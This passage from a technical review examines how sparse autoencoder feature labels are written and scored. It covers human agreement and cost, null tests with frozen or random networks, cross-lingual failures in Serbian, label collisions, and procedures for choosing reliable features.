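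Chen then built a cleaner simulation test by cutting passages at random points around the activation. Jev, a commercial model, scored 0.331 with the right labels and 0.013 with labels from other features, so it was using the labels. It had scored higher on Neuronpedia's passages (0.478), but those were also shorter and had a different mix of examples. The two sets of scores ranked the features similarly, with a correlation of 0.73. The shortcuts are therefore a bigger problem for measuring how good a label is than for comparing two labels.

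However, even feature rankings can change with the set-up. *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (2026) found that the choice of text and the random draw of examples affected scores more than the SAE's design did, and changed which features scored highest. Chen recommends reporting, alongside every published score, the best score a rule can get without the label.

### Agreement with people, and cost

Paulo and colleagues asked people to rate, from 1 to 4, how well 81 labels described the activations in particular passages. The table shows how closely each automated score followed those ratings, and the cost of scoring 100,000 features on 100 passages each at 2024 prices. The costs are based on using Llama 70B as the judge, except for embedding, which needs only a small model.

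| Score | Rank correlation with human ratings | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Fuzzing | 0.69 | $676 |
| Simulation | 0.60 | $3,600 |
| Detection | 0.59 | $588 |
| Embedding | 0.32 | $50 |

The simulation cost is for the cheaper of two methods, but some commercial models don't support that method. The other method would cost $18,700 with Llama and $219,100 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

Agreement was higher on the intruder test, where people and models do the same task. Across features, Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy had a correlation of 0.84 with human accuracy, close to the 0.87 between two people on a smaller sample. The correlation was only 0.64 for the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B, so agreement with people depends on which model is the judge.

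A correlation of 0.6 or 0.7 is good enough to compare two dictionaries' labels on average, but not to trust the score of any one label. Kim and colleagues point out that when language models both write and score the labels, their errors can go unnoticed. Using a different model as a second judge is only a partial check, because both models could make the same mistake. When Liu and colleagues did this, the two models agreed on 87% of pass-or-fail decisions for output labels and 80% of those for the connection between input and output.

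Paulo and colleagues estimated that writing labels for a million features would cost $200, so testing a label by detection costs about 30 times as much as writing it. The agent that Liu and colleagues built used about 760,000 tokens per feature, roughly 40 times as many as a fuzzing test on 100 passages, and would need over 12 billion for a dictionary of 16,384 features. In 2024, EleutherAI suggested using cheap labels and scores to find the relevant features, and using agents only on those.

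## Does a high interpretability score show that a feature is real?

A high score shows that a label predicts when a feature fires, at least on the test text. It does not show that the feature is real, meaning that it matches something the language model learned and uses. Two research groups tested whether the scores support that larger claim by using random numbers in place of learned ones, one group in parts of the SAE and the other in the language model. Many scores stayed close to their usual values in both cases, although some of the "random" SAEs could still learn a good deal.

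### Freezing parts of the autoencoder

Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, trained ordinary SAEs alongside three restricted versions:

- With a frozen decoder, every decoder direction keeps its random starting value, and only the encoder learns.
- With a frozen encoder, every encoder direction stays random, so a random projection decides when each feature fires. The decoder learns.
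- With a soft-frozen decoder, each decoder direction can move, but its cosine similarity with its random starting direction must stay at 0.8 or above. The encoder learns freely.

The SAEs were trained on layers 12 and 19 of Gemma 2 2B and layer 16 of Llama 3 8B, using 500 million tokens each. The Gemma dictionaries had 73,728 features. The main designs were BatchTopK and JumpReLU. Most comparisons used an L0 of 160.

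The main results compare restricted SAEs with fully trained ones on three measures. A judge using automatically written labels was right 87% of the time for a restricted SAE and 90% for a fully trained one, where guessing would give 50%. The probing test classifies texts using only the one feature that best separates two groups, such as positive and negative reviews. Accuracy was 0.69 for the restricted SAE and 0.72 for the fully trained one. The causal editing test swaps feature strengths between two words, for example to make the model place Paris in Japan while still saying that Parisians speak French. The restricted SAE scored 0.73 and the fully trained one 0.72.

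No single restricted version achieved all three results. The interpretability and editing figures belong to the soft-frozen decoder and the probing figure to the frozen decoder. These are the BatchTopK results for layer 12 of Gemma:

| Version | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
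| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

"Match" overstates how close these results are. Across 30 comparisons, covering both designs and all three layers, the fully trained SAE was significantly better at reconstruction every time, at probing 21 times and at editing 20 times. Each version had only three training runs, so the remaining comparisons aren't evidence of a tie. The probing gap was also wider at layer 19, where the trained BatchTopK SAE scored 0.81 and the best restricted one scored 0.76.

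Some of these gaps are small enough to be noise. *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?* (Chanin, 2026) scored the same SAE from layer 12 of Gemma 2 2B five times, changing only the random seed of the test. Two single scores had to differ by at least 0.016 on automated interpretability, or 0.035 on single-feature probing, for the difference to be reliable. If those thresholds roughly carry over, the gap between 0.87 and 0.90 is real but small.

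### How much can a soft-frozen decoder learn?

The label score depends only on when a feature fires, which the encoder determines. In the version that scored 0.87, the encoder was free to learn, so the result shows that a feature can have a good label even if its decoder direction is mostly random. A similarity of 0.8 means that 64% of the direction's squared length still lies along its random start (0.8² = 0.64). Someone who steered a model with such a feature would add mostly that random direction, and the label score would not reveal this.

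The frozen encoder better tests whether random firing patterns look readable. About 30% of its features scored above 0.7. Even if those features had perfect scores and the rest scored exactly 0.7, the average would be 0.79, well short of 0.90. So training the encoder makes features more readable. Random projections still do surprisingly well, and the best features from the restricted SAEs had labels as specific as "names of sports teams".

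The soft-frozen decoder has room to learn a lot, because its directions can easily align partially with a target. Korznikov and colleagues argue that it has essentially no chance of representing a given concept. They calculate that the probability that any of its 73,728 directions can reach an arbitrary target is below 10⁻³¹⁵, which is correct for exact alignment. But a direction with a similarity of 0.8 to its start can also have a similarity of 0.6 to any direction at right angles to that start, because 0.8² + 0.6² = 1. By comparison, two random directions in Gemma's 2,304-dimensional space typically have a similarity of only about 0.02.

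An appendix to the study reports results with a tighter limit, which help show how much this freedom matters. The second column below gives the highest similarity that a decoder direction could have with a concept perpendicular to the decoder's starting direction.

| Minimum similarity to start | Possible similarity to concept | Explained variance | Probing | Causal editing |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
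| No limit | 1 | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| 0.8 | 0.60 | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| 0.9 | 0.44 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.71 |
| 0.95 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 0.68 |
| 1 (frozen) | 0 | 0.43 | 0.67 | 0.56 |

(The frozen decoder does worse at reconstruction here than in the earlier table because that one drew its random directions to match the overall spread of real activations. This table uses uniformly random directions throughout.)

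The editing score averages how often the intended fact changes and how often other facts stay the same. An edit that did nothing would score 0 on the first and 1 on the second, for an average of 0.5. Above that baseline, the fully frozen decoder keeps only about a quarter of the trained SAE's advantage, while a decoder that can turn by just 18 degrees (the 0.95 row) keeps most of it. Restricted SAEs came close to the trained BatchTopK SAEs at layer 19 of Gemma and on Llama, but those results are uninformative because the trained SAEs' edits barely worked, scoring 0.51 and 0.53.

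Probing is different because full freezing barely hurts it. Korznikov and colleagues suggest that in a dictionary this large, some features will match almost any concept by chance. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (2025) similarly warns that, because of multiple testing, a search through thousands of features will turn up many apparent correlations with any target. If 1% of 73,728 features separated the examples by luck, a researcher would have 737 to choose from. Such luck can't explain the average label scores, though, because those came from 200 features picked at random rather than from the best ones.

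The limit of 0.8 is based on observations of an ordinary JumpReLU SAE during training. After 5% of training, its explained variance had reached 0.80, compared with 0.86 at the end, but most decoder directions had barely moved. Korznikov and colleagues call this lazy training, and suspect that ordinary SAEs do much of their reconstruction with directions that are still nearly random.

Repeated training runs give evidence that at least some features are real. Paulo and Belrose found that two runs shared 30% to 42% of their features, with cosine similarities of at least 0.7, or angles of at most about 46 degrees. Random starting directions from different runs are almost at right angles, so the two features in each matching pair must together have turned by at least about 44 degrees. The obvious explanation is that structure in the activations drew them together.

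### What happens when the true features are known?

Nobody has a list of Gemma's features, so the frozen baselines can't show directly whether an SAE found the right ones. Korznikov and colleagues also built artificial activations from 3,200 known features in 100 dimensions. BatchTopK, JumpReLU and Matryoshka SAEs explained about 71% of the variance but recovered only 7% to 9% of the features. They mostly found the frequent ones, which helps explain the good reconstruction, since frequent features contribute more to the average error.

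The TopK SAE did much better, recovering 43% of the features, and 99.9% in a simpler version of the experiment. Korznikov and colleagues attribute this to the artificial setting, because restricted TopK SAEs still came close to fully trained ones on Gemma. But that comparison relies on measures that their paper shows to be insensitive. If probing and editing scores can't distinguish trained dictionaries from restricted ones, similar scores on Gemma don't show that TopK failed to recover the model's features.

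The 9% figure shouldn't be applied to language models. Two random directions in 100 dimensions have a typical similarity of 0.1, about five times as high as two random directions in Gemma's activation space, so the artificial features interfere with each other more. They also occurred independently, unlike real concepts. Korznikov and colleagues argue, however, that SAEs that fail in this easy case are unlikely to do better with realistic correlations.

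Korznikov and colleagues then repeated the test on *SynthSAEBench* (Chanin and Garriga-Alonso, 2026), a more realistic benchmark that generates artificial activations from correlated, hierarchical features. They measured how similar each true feature was to its closest match in the dictionary. The average was 0.64 to 0.83 for TopK, depending on the sparsity, and 0.31 to 0.50 for the other three designs, which still explained 77% to 89% of the variance. TopK did best on both benchmarks, but both also showed that an SAE can reconstruct activations well without recovering the true features. Explained variance is therefore weak evidence that an SAE's features are the ones that generated the data.

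### Autoencoders trained on random transformers

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, randomised the language model rather than the SAEs. They took Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, replaced learned weights with random ones in several ways, and trained SAEs on the models' activations on ordinary text. In many of these settings, the label scores and reconstruction quality were similar to those for the trained models. A transformer with random weights has learned nothing about language, so its features can't be concepts it acquired in training.

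Part of the explanation is that text is already sparse before a model does anything to it. Each position holds one token out of tens of thousands, which amounts to a code with a single active entry. Suppose that an activation is x = Dz, where z is a sparse list of strengths and the columns of D are directions. Multiplying by a random matrix W gives

Wx = (WD)z

The directions are new but the strengths in z are unchanged, so an SAE can recover the strengths as well as before if the new directions are still distinct enough. Real transformers also contain nonlinear steps, but Heap and colleagues found in small experiments that random networks preserved sparse structure and sometimes seemed to increase it. Even random inputs with no structure looked fairly sparse after passing through a small random network. Heap and colleagues don't know which of these effects matters most in the random transformers.

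The features that come from this structure are often very easy to label. In the forum thread *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*, which discussed the first version of the paper, one commenter pointed out that SAEs on random models learn many features that fire on a single token, and that all three random-model features shown in the appendix did this. A judge can easily apply a hypothesis as simple as "fires on this token".

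Bricken and colleagues saw the same thing in 2023, when they ran a similar control on their one-layer model. The random version had single-token features such as "span" and "nature". Its other features fired on seemingly arbitrary parts of recognisable contexts, such as code, and the researchers couldn't find interpretations that made much sense.

An average can hide a difference like that completely, as an invented example shows:

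| | Share of single-token features | Their score | Score of other features | Average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Trained model | 40% | 0.95 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Random model | 80% | 0.95 | 0.50 | 0.86 |

Most of the trained model's features here describe something beyond a single token, while the random model has few such features. The labels for these features do better than guessing only in the trained model.

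Heap and colleagues tried to measure this difference with the entropy of the tokens on which a feature fires. Entropy is zero for a feature that fires on only one token and higher for one that fires on many. They found differences between trained and random models that the label scores did not show, though they call the analysis preliminary. A feature that fires on unrelated tokens would also have high entropy, so the measure is useful only alongside a test of the label.

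The paper's conclusions have narrowed since it first appeared. Its original title, *Sparse Autoencoders Can Interpret Randomly Initialized Transformers*, could be read as suggesting that SAE features are an illusion. In the January 2026 version, Heap and colleagues instead blame the metrics, and say their result doesn't imply that SAEs on trained models fail to learn meaningful features. They also observe that features from trained models are more complex and abstract than those from random ones, especially in later layers.

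Single-token features don't explain the frozen encoder's success, since "names of sports teams" isn't a single token. But Korznikov and colleagues used a trained model, and if that model already places the names of sports teams near each other in its activations, a random projection can pick them out by chance. The model would then have learned the grouping, even though the SAE found it by accident and the model may not use it as a unit.

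### Which claims survive?

The null tests show that an SAE hasn't necessarily found the model's own features just because its average label score is high, its reconstruction is good, or one well-chosen feature predicts a concept.

Unreliable measures also weaken claims that one SAE design is better than another. Chanin trained four similar Matryoshka variants three times each, and only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. When the test removed 500 features at a time, scores on two other measures from the same benchmark got worse as the SAEs trained, which, taken at face value, would mean that an untrained SAE is better than a trained one.

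Korznikov and colleagues conclude in their abstract that current SAEs do not reliably decompose a model's internal mechanisms. The synthetic experiment is some evidence for this, but the frozen baselines are much weaker evidence, because a measure that gives similar scores to good and bad dictionaries can't show that the trained dictionary is bad. They end the paper more cautiously, saying that it is not a verdict on SAEs as a paradigm.

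If a feature from a frozen encoder is labeled "names of sports teams" and fires on those names in new text, the label is still accurate, and the feature could be useful for finding such text. A claim about the model needs other evidence. For example, when Bricken and colleagues switched off their Arabic-script feature, the model's predictions of Arabic text got worse.

Researchers can also make the scores themselves more informative by always reporting a random baseline. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three restricted versions next to any new SAE design and comparing them one measure at a time. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025), named after a brain-scanning study that found apparent activity in a dead fish, turns the comparison into a significance test. If b out of B randomised networks score at least as high as the real one, then

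p = (1 + b) / (B + 1)

If none of 19 randomised networks scores as high as the real one, p is 0.05. A small p-value shows that training affected the score, but not that any particular label is right.

### From predicting a feature to showing that the model uses it

A feature can pass every null test and still have little effect on the model. *Null Controls Are Necessary but Not Sufficient* (2026) reports an experiment with TopK SAEs on two layers each of Pythia-160M and Pythia-410M. The experiment paired every feature with the next token most over-represented where the feature fired, and accepted the pairing if that token was more than four times as common there as usual. This rule rejected all 16 fake features, which included random directions, scrambled features and nearly dead ones.

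The next step was to remove each SAE's 150 most strongly paired features from the model's activations, one at a time. If a feature helps predict its token, removing it should hurt predictions of that token more than other predictions. This happened for 45% of the features that could be evaluated, compared with 0.5% of control features that were about equally active. The share ranged from 24% to 58% across layers.

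The pairings carry real information about what the model uses, but more than half of the strong ones were wrong or unconfirmed. The true share of these features that matter may be higher than 45%, because redundant routes can mask the effect of removing a feature and small effects are hard to detect. For typical features, the share could well be lower, since the experiment started with the strongest pairings in each dictionary.

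## Where do approximately correct labels go wrong?

Even when a model uses a feature, the feature's label may be only partly right. The label can be too broad or too narrow. It can be right only when the feature fires strongly, or only in familiar kinds of text. It can also be equally true of other features. The table shows what each problem would look like for an invented feature labelled "political leaders". A false positive occurs when the label predicts firing but the feature doesn't fire, and a false negative occurs when the feature fires but the label doesn't predict it.

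| Problem | Example | Error |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Too broad | The feature fires on presidents but not on mayors | False positives |
| Too narrow | It also fires on chief executives | False negatives |
| Right only at strong activations | It fires strongly on leaders and weakly on parliament buildings | False negatives among weak activations |
| Right only in familiar text | It fires on leaders in English but often not in Serbian | False positives in Serbian |
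| Equally true of other features | Ten other features also fire on political leaders | None for this feature, but the label doesn't pick it out |

False positives and false negatives swap when someone uses the feature as a detector. If a feature labelled "deception" doesn't activate on a deceptive passage, that is a false positive for the label, which predicts activation there, but a false negative for the detector.

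### Labels that are too broad and too narrow at once

Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023), in *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, counted false positives and false negatives in OpenAI's labels for neurons in GPT-2 XL. They sampled 300 labels from the top 0.6%, the roughly 1,700 with simulation scores of at least 0.8. To find false positives, they had GPT-3.5 list 20 words or phrases that fit each label and put each one in a sentence, then checked whether the neuron fired. To find false negatives, they collected text on which the neuron fired and asked GPT-3.5 whether the text fit the label.

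On average, a neuron fired on only 64% of the strings its label covered, and the label covered only 50% of the strings the neuron fired on. One neuron, labeled "years, specifically four-digit years", fired on "1959" but not on "2003", and it also fired in a sentence about revamping a website.

Random passages rarely reveal that a label is too broad, as with the label for "stop", and each simulation score used only five random passages. If a neuron fires only on "2000" but its label also covers "2001", and one passage in 1,000 contains "2001", the chance that at least one of the five contains it is about 0.5%.

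Some labels are too vague to test properly. It is unclear whether "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" includes question marks. Over 30% of OpenAI's labels contained the phrase "related to", and a label like "mentions of pizza and related food items" might or might not include other Italian food. Huang and colleagues suggest that a formal language, such as a programming language, might be better for explanations than English.

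They also tested the labels by intervention. Given "The year after 2023 is", a model should answer 2024. If some neurons carry the year, then replacing their values with those from a run on "The year after 2000 is" should change the answer to 2001. On most tasks, choosing neurons by their labels worked about as well as choosing them at random. Choosing neurons whose activations closely tracked the relevant words worked much better, so the labels were a poor guide to which neurons carried the information.

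This doesn't show that every label was wrong about its neuron's effects, because Huang and colleagues never found a task on which changing a single neuron was enough. Labels for SAE features may also do better than these 2023 labels for neurons. Paulo and colleagues later found that an intervention test could explain some SAE features that other scores missed.

### When a better label wouldn't help

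A feature can also fail to fire on text that looks like its usual examples. Tian, Tian and Hu (2025), in *Measuring Sparse Autoencoder Feature Sensitivity*, tested for this without using labels. They gave 15 passages that activate a feature to GPT-4.1 mini, had it write 10 similar ones, and measured how many of the new passages activated the feature.

The main test used an SAE with about a million features, trained on Gemma 2 2B. Of 1,347 features with interpretability scores of at least 0.9, 82 (6%) fired on half or fewer of the new passages, and 23 fired on a fifth or fewer. In a blinded check, people rated 79% of the passages that had failed to activate a feature as indistinguishable from its real examples, compared with 83% of passages that did activate it. It would be hard to write a label that predicted these misses. Feature absorption is one known cause of them.

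Most features did well, but the test left out 79% of the features in this SAE because they fired too rarely or didn't fire reliably on short excerpts. Misses were more common in wider SAEs. In SAEs with about 65,000 features, features fired on an average of 92% to 94% of the new passages, compared with 85% to 87% in SAEs with a million.

Tian and colleagues also tried adding automatically written labels to the prompt, which made the new passages less likely to activate the feature. They suspect that the labels were often too general, so the language model wrote text that fit the label but didn't activate the feature.

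### Labels that fit only strong activations

In 2024, Templeton and colleagues measured how well labels fit at different activation strengths. They had Claude 3 Opus rate about 1,000 activations for each of four hand-picked features. The labels fit all the strong activations well, but the weak ones less well. For example, the Golden Gate Bridge feature fired weakly on other bridges and tourist attractions, and a feature for transport infrastructure fired weakly on assembly instructions about which holes to use for particular parts.

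Templeton and colleagues gave several possible reasons. Activation strength might represent the model's confidence that a concept is present, or it might distinguish central examples from loosely related ones. The SAE might also have separated the concepts imperfectly, or the label might be slightly wrong in a way that shows up only at low strengths. If strength represents confidence, the label needs only a note about strength, but if the SAE has mixed two concepts, the label omits one of them.

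They weren't very worried, because strong activations affect the model most. They had also found that setting weak activations to zero could make features more specific without much harm to the reconstruction. But weak activations were often still related to the label, so someone using the feature as a detector would lose some correct detections by zeroing them.

*Capturing Polysemanticity with PRISM* (Kopf, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) found the same pattern when it compared descriptions across quarters of the activation range. Descriptions did about as well as usual in the top quarter and worse in the lower ones.

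### The same sentences in Serbian

Templeton and colleagues found it difficult to measure how often features miss text that fits their labels. As a basic check, they tested the Golden Gate Bridge feature on the first sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages, including Russian, Korean and Greek. It was the most active feature in every language. But the check covered only one hand-picked feature, for a famous landmark, and used sentences that name it.

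In *How Far Do Auto-Interpretation Labels Generalize*, Karne (2026) ran a much larger test using Serbian, which people write in both the Latin and Cyrillic alphabets. Software can convert exactly between the two, changing the alphabet but not the language, wording or meaning. The study used 300 sentences from news, educational and travel texts, each in English, Russian and both Serbian alphabets. Every version also had a paraphrase and an unrelated sentence of similar length for comparison, making 3,600 texts in all.

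Karne ran these through Gemma-3-27B and recorded which SAE features were active at the last token of each text. The overlap between two texts is the number of features active in both, divided by the number active in at least one. English sentences and their Russian paraphrases had an average overlap of 0.39, compared with 0.13 for unrelated English and Russian sentences. If each text activates 22 features, paraphrases share about 12 and unrelated sentences about 5. The two Serbian versions had an overlap of 0.73. Many features therefore seem to respond to meaning rather than to a particular language.

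To test the labels, Karne then selected features that fired on both the English original and the Russian paraphrase of a sentence, retrieved their labels from Neuronpedia, and kept the features whose labels described content rather than spelling or language. The table shows how often these features failed to fire on other versions of the same sentence.

| Layer | English paraphrase | Russian original | Serbian, Latin | Serbian, Cyrillic |
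| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 16 | 14.8% | 16.6% | 20.8% | 21.3% |
| 31 | 9.2% | 13.7% | 20.4% | 22.6% |
| 40 | 9.1% | 15.6% | 22.2% | 25.9% |
| 53 | 7.3% | 15.4% | 25.6% | 34.6% |

At layer 53, the rate averaged 30.1% for the two Serbian versions, about four times the rate for English paraphrases. One feature labelled "political leaders" fired on the English, Russian and Latin-alphabet Serbian versions of a sentence about the Chinese leader Hu, but not on the Cyrillic one. The features still partly tracked meaning, since they did not fire on at least 77% of unrelated sentences at every layer.

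Karne chose features using English and Russian for two reasons. The two texts differ in language, alphabet and wording, so a feature that fires on both probably responds to something in their meaning. Also, choosing features on one of the two Serbian versions would have favoured that version's alphabet in the comparison between them.

However, selecting only sentences where the feature fired on the English original makes Serbian look worse relative to English. Suppose a feature fires on 80% of the relevant sentences in every language, its misses in one language are unrelated to its misses in another, and it always treats an English sentence and its paraphrase alike. Among the selected sentences, it will never miss the English paraphrase but will still miss 20% of the Serbian versions. The selection creates this whole gap, since the feature is equally reliable in both languages. Karne therefore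 treats the differences between languages as upper bounds. The comparison between the two Serbian alphabets doesn't have this problem, because the selection used neither of them.

Not every miss shows that a label failed in Serbian, either. Karne checked 60 Serbian misses by hand. The label at least partly fitted the feature's strongest examples in 92% of cases, but the missed sentence at least partly contained the labelled concept in only 58%. For example, a feature labelled "emergency preparedness" fired on the English and Russian versions of a sentence about negotiating with prisoners. If the concept isn't in the sentence, the feature's silence in Serbian is consistent with the label. The errors are false negatives in English and Russian, where the feature fires even though the label doesn't apply, so the label is too narrow. The study also measured activation only at the last token, so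 a feature that fired only on a relevant word earlier in the sentence still counted as a miss.

The difference between the alphabets is the strongest result, because it can't come from meaning or wording. At layer 53, features failed to fire on the Cyrillic version 1.35 times as often as on the Latin one, but at layer 16 there was almost no difference. Karne suggests that features are less reliable on text that was rare in training. English accounts for 40% to 45% of web pages in a large public crawl, Russian for 6% to 7% and Serbian for under 0.3%, and Serbian web text is probably more often in the Latin alphabet. The order of the miss rates fits this explanation, but the study didn't test it directly. A more general feature might also fire in place of the missing one, so the model would still have some of the information.

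A label can also fail on unfamiliar text within a single language. Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) argue in *Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Reasoning Features in Language Models* that a feature that seems to represent reasoning may instead track words that usually accompany it. For example, a feature that fires on "therefore" would look like a reasoning feature in a collection of worked solutions. They test for this by inserting suspected cue words into other text to see whether the feature activates, and by using a language model to look for counterexamples.

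### One label for 101 features

An accurate label can fail to identify its feature because other features share it. McCann (2026), in *Descriptive Collision in Sparse Autoencoder Auto-Interpretability*, examined 722 features from Gemma 2 2B and Pythia-70M that researchers had labelled by hand. The features had only 235 different labels, and 82% of them shared a label with at least one other feature. The label "plural nouns" appeared on 101 features.

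Identifying one feature out of 722 takes 9.5 bits of information. The labels supply about 6.65 bits on average, which leaves as much uncertainty as a choice among seven equally likely features. "The model uses its plural-noun feature" could refer to many features. Tests of one feature at a time can't detect this because they don't measure whether the label fits other features equally well.

The 82% figure is a poor estimate for a whole dictionary because the researchers had labelled many closely related features. The most common labels in this collection mostly concern singular and plural nouns or verbs. Some of the repetition would also disappear if labels included the feature's location, since 60 of the 106 repeated labels appear in more than one layer. "Plural nouns" would still repeat, because its 101 features come from 18 locations, an average of nearly six each. McCann expects automatically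 written labels to overlap even more but hasn't measured this. Some of those labels are much more specific, though, such as the one for country names in Supreme Court citations.

McCann proposes testing each label against other features that fire on similar text. A judge sees two passages, one where only the labelled feature fires and one where only the other feature fires, and picks the passage that better fits the label. A label that fits both features equally well would score about 50%. McCann hasn't run this test, which would take roughly 32 times as much compute as ordinary detection scoring with the suggested settings.

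An easier proposal is to divide a label's score by the number of features that share it. But the count includes only identical labels, so rewording "plural nouns" as "nouns in the plural" would raise the score without making the label more informative. It would help more to include details the researchers had already noted, such as that some of the "plural nouns" features fire in algebra or in scientific text.

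### Revising the label

Counterexamples can help correct a label that is too broad. Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi (2025), in *Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations*, search for sentences that resemble a feature's activating examples but don't activate it. A label that covers these sentences needs revision. Their method repeatedly refines labels using a tree search over alternatives, and breaks each label into components so that it can describe a feature with more than one trigger. They report that both the tree search and the components improved the labels.

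To find out that a label is too narrow, the labeller needs examples that activate the feature but that the label doesn't cover, including examples that activate it only weakly. Sentences that don't activate the feature can't reveal this problem. Revising the label also does little to help when a feature fires on only some of a set of seemingly identical passages.

Another remedy is to give each feature several descriptions. PRISM, developed by Kopf and colleagues, takes 1,000 texts from the top 1% of a feature's activation range, sorts them into five groups by meaning, and has a language model describe each group. To test a description, PRISM has a language model write ten texts that fit it. The description's score is the probability that the feature is more active on one of these texts than on a random text, so a score of 0.5 is no better than chance.

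| Units | Earlier method, one label | PRISM, average of five | PRISM, best of five |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-2 XL neurons | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.85 |
| Llama 3.1 8B neurons | 0.55 | 0.52 | 0.71 |
| GPT-2 small SAE features | 0.57 | 0.51 | 0.57 |
| Gemma SAE features | 0.58 | 0.43 | 0.54 |

The best of PRISM's five descriptions did much better than a single label for neurons, but not for SAE features. Even the gains for neurons partly reflect having five attempts, since the average PRISM description was no better than a single label. PRISM's descriptions of each Gemma feature were more alike than those for the other models, and for one Gemma feature all five were about time. Several descriptions are less useful if a feature has only one main trigger. PRISM also draws its examples from the top 1% of the activation range, so it doesn't solve the problem with weak activations.

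### Stating where a label holds

A label can also include the range over which someone has tested it. For the invented "political leaders" feature, it might read "political leaders, tested on English news; often inactive in Serbian; not tested on weak activations". This wouldn't make the feature more reliable, but readers would know that it may be inactive on a Serbian text that mentions a leader. The label could also include whether the tests covered near misses and similar features.

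Karne suggests drawing the labeller's examples from several languages, or flagging features that respond inconsistently to equivalent texts, but hasn't tested either idea. Both require equivalent texts, which take work to produce. In the Serbian study, native speakers corrected 29% of the Serbian paraphrases a language model had written.

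## How can a usable subset of features be chosen?

Someone who uses an SAE usually needs only a few features from its dictionary, or a few hundred, with labels that are good enough for one purpose. They can filter the dictionary in stages and then test the remaining features on data not used for filtering. This test is essential because a search through thousands of features will nearly always find some that look good by luck.

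### A procedure

Take an invented example, in which a company has an SAE with 16,384 features and wants the ones related to customer complaints.

1. State the claim. "This feature fires on complaints", "this feature fires more often on complaints than on other messages" and "boosting this feature makes the model write complaints" need different tests.
2. Set aside features that never fire on the company's text or fire on nearly all of it.
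3. Screen the remaining features by label score, if the claim depends on the label.
4. Rank the survivors by relevance to the task, using either a contrast between two sets of text or an effect on the model's output.
5. Look for near-duplicates among the top features.
6. Repeat the decisive test on fresh data.
7. Report how many features entered and left each step.

The company should also choose the SAE, the layer and the pass marks in step 1. Carlson (2025), in *Making Interpretable Discoveries from Unstructured Data*, suggests that researchers register their choice of SAE before an analysis. This prevents them from trying several SAEs and reporting only the one with the most favourable results.

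Step 2 needs care because some seemingly dead features fire on other text and some very frequent ones are useful. *Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* found that, in film reviews, the feature most useful for predicting sentiment fired on 74% of sentences. A strict frequency limit would have removed it.

### Screening by label score

A useless label can score well by chance. Suppose a judge who relies on a useless label is right half the time. On a test of 20 passages, the judge has a 0.6% chance of getting at least 16 right, so if all 16,384 labels were useless, about 97 would still score 80% or more. On 20 new passages, those 97 would average 50%, and probably at most one or two would reach 80% again. If the first test used 100 passages, a useless label would almost never score 80% or more.

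Meng and colleagues built a stricter screen because they needed reliable labels to train SAEVerbalizer. They first inspected 200 features by hand, chosen at random from the about 262,000 in an SAE trained on Gemma 3 27B. For 155 of these, the examples that activated the feature most strongly had no coherent pattern. Of the other 45, only 23 (11.5% of the sample) had an accurate label on Neuronpedia.

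Their filter has two stages. In each, a language model reads the label and some of the examples that activate the feature most strongly, with the activating tokens marked. It rates how consistent the marked tokens are and how specific the label is, each from 1 to 5. It also decides which examples fit the label.

| Stage | Examples | Minimum for both ratings | Examples that must fit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
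| First | Up to 12 | 3 | 75% |
| Second, for training | Up to 8 | 4 | 87.5% |
| Second, "gold" standard | Up to 8 | 5 | 87.5% |

The second stage also gives low ratings to labels that list several unrelated things, even if each example fits something on the list. Judging by the sizes of the resulting datasets, 5% to 10% of the features in the hand-checked SAE met the training standard, compared with at least 19% in an SAE from an earlier layer of the same model.

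Meng and colleagues inspected 50 of the labels that passed the filter and found them generally sound. But the filter uses only text that strongly activates the feature, so it can reject a vague label but can't detect when the feature doesn't activate on text the label covers, or when the label is wrong for weak activations. Meng and colleagues also didn't measure how many good features the filter rejected.

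### Do independent labellers agree?

Another way to screen labels is to have several models write one and see whether they agree. Kim and colleagues did this with three models. Their software splits each label into phrases and groups phrases with similar meanings. With N labellers, the agreement score is

S = (1/N) Σₖ wₖ(nₖ − 1)/(N − 1)

where nₖ is the number of labellers with a phrase in group k and wₖ is the total weight of the phrases in that group. Each labeller has a weight of 1, divided equally among its phrases. If all three write the same single phrase, the score is 1. If two agree and the third writes something else, it is (1/3) × 2 × (1/2), or one-third.

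Low agreement between labellers is a good reason to look at a feature more closely, although it can also arise because the labellers saw different examples. High agreement is weaker evidence, because labellers can miss the same things, such as weak activations. Kim and colleagues combined agreement with label scores and human judgement, but did not test how well agreement works as a filter by itself.

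### Do other training runs find the same feature?

A feature that reappears when the SAE is retrained seems less likely to be an accident of one run. *Position* (2025), which argues that researchers should prioritise such consistency, reports that features that match well across runs also tend to have similar labels. This suggests that a stable feature's label will carry over to another run, but the label can be equally vague in both.

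Jedryszek and Crook tested whether stability across random seeds helps find readable features in Boltz-1, the protein-structure model. They trained SAEs from three seeds, matched each feature in one SAE to a partner in each of the other two, and averaged the cosine similarities between the feature's decoder direction and those of its partners. Of 141 features, 17 had an average of at least 0.5. Nine of those 17 (53%) passed the intruder test, compared with 8 of the other 124 (6%). Testing only the 17 stable features would take 1.9 tests per readable feature, instead of 8.3 when testing all 141, but would miss nearly half of the readable ones.

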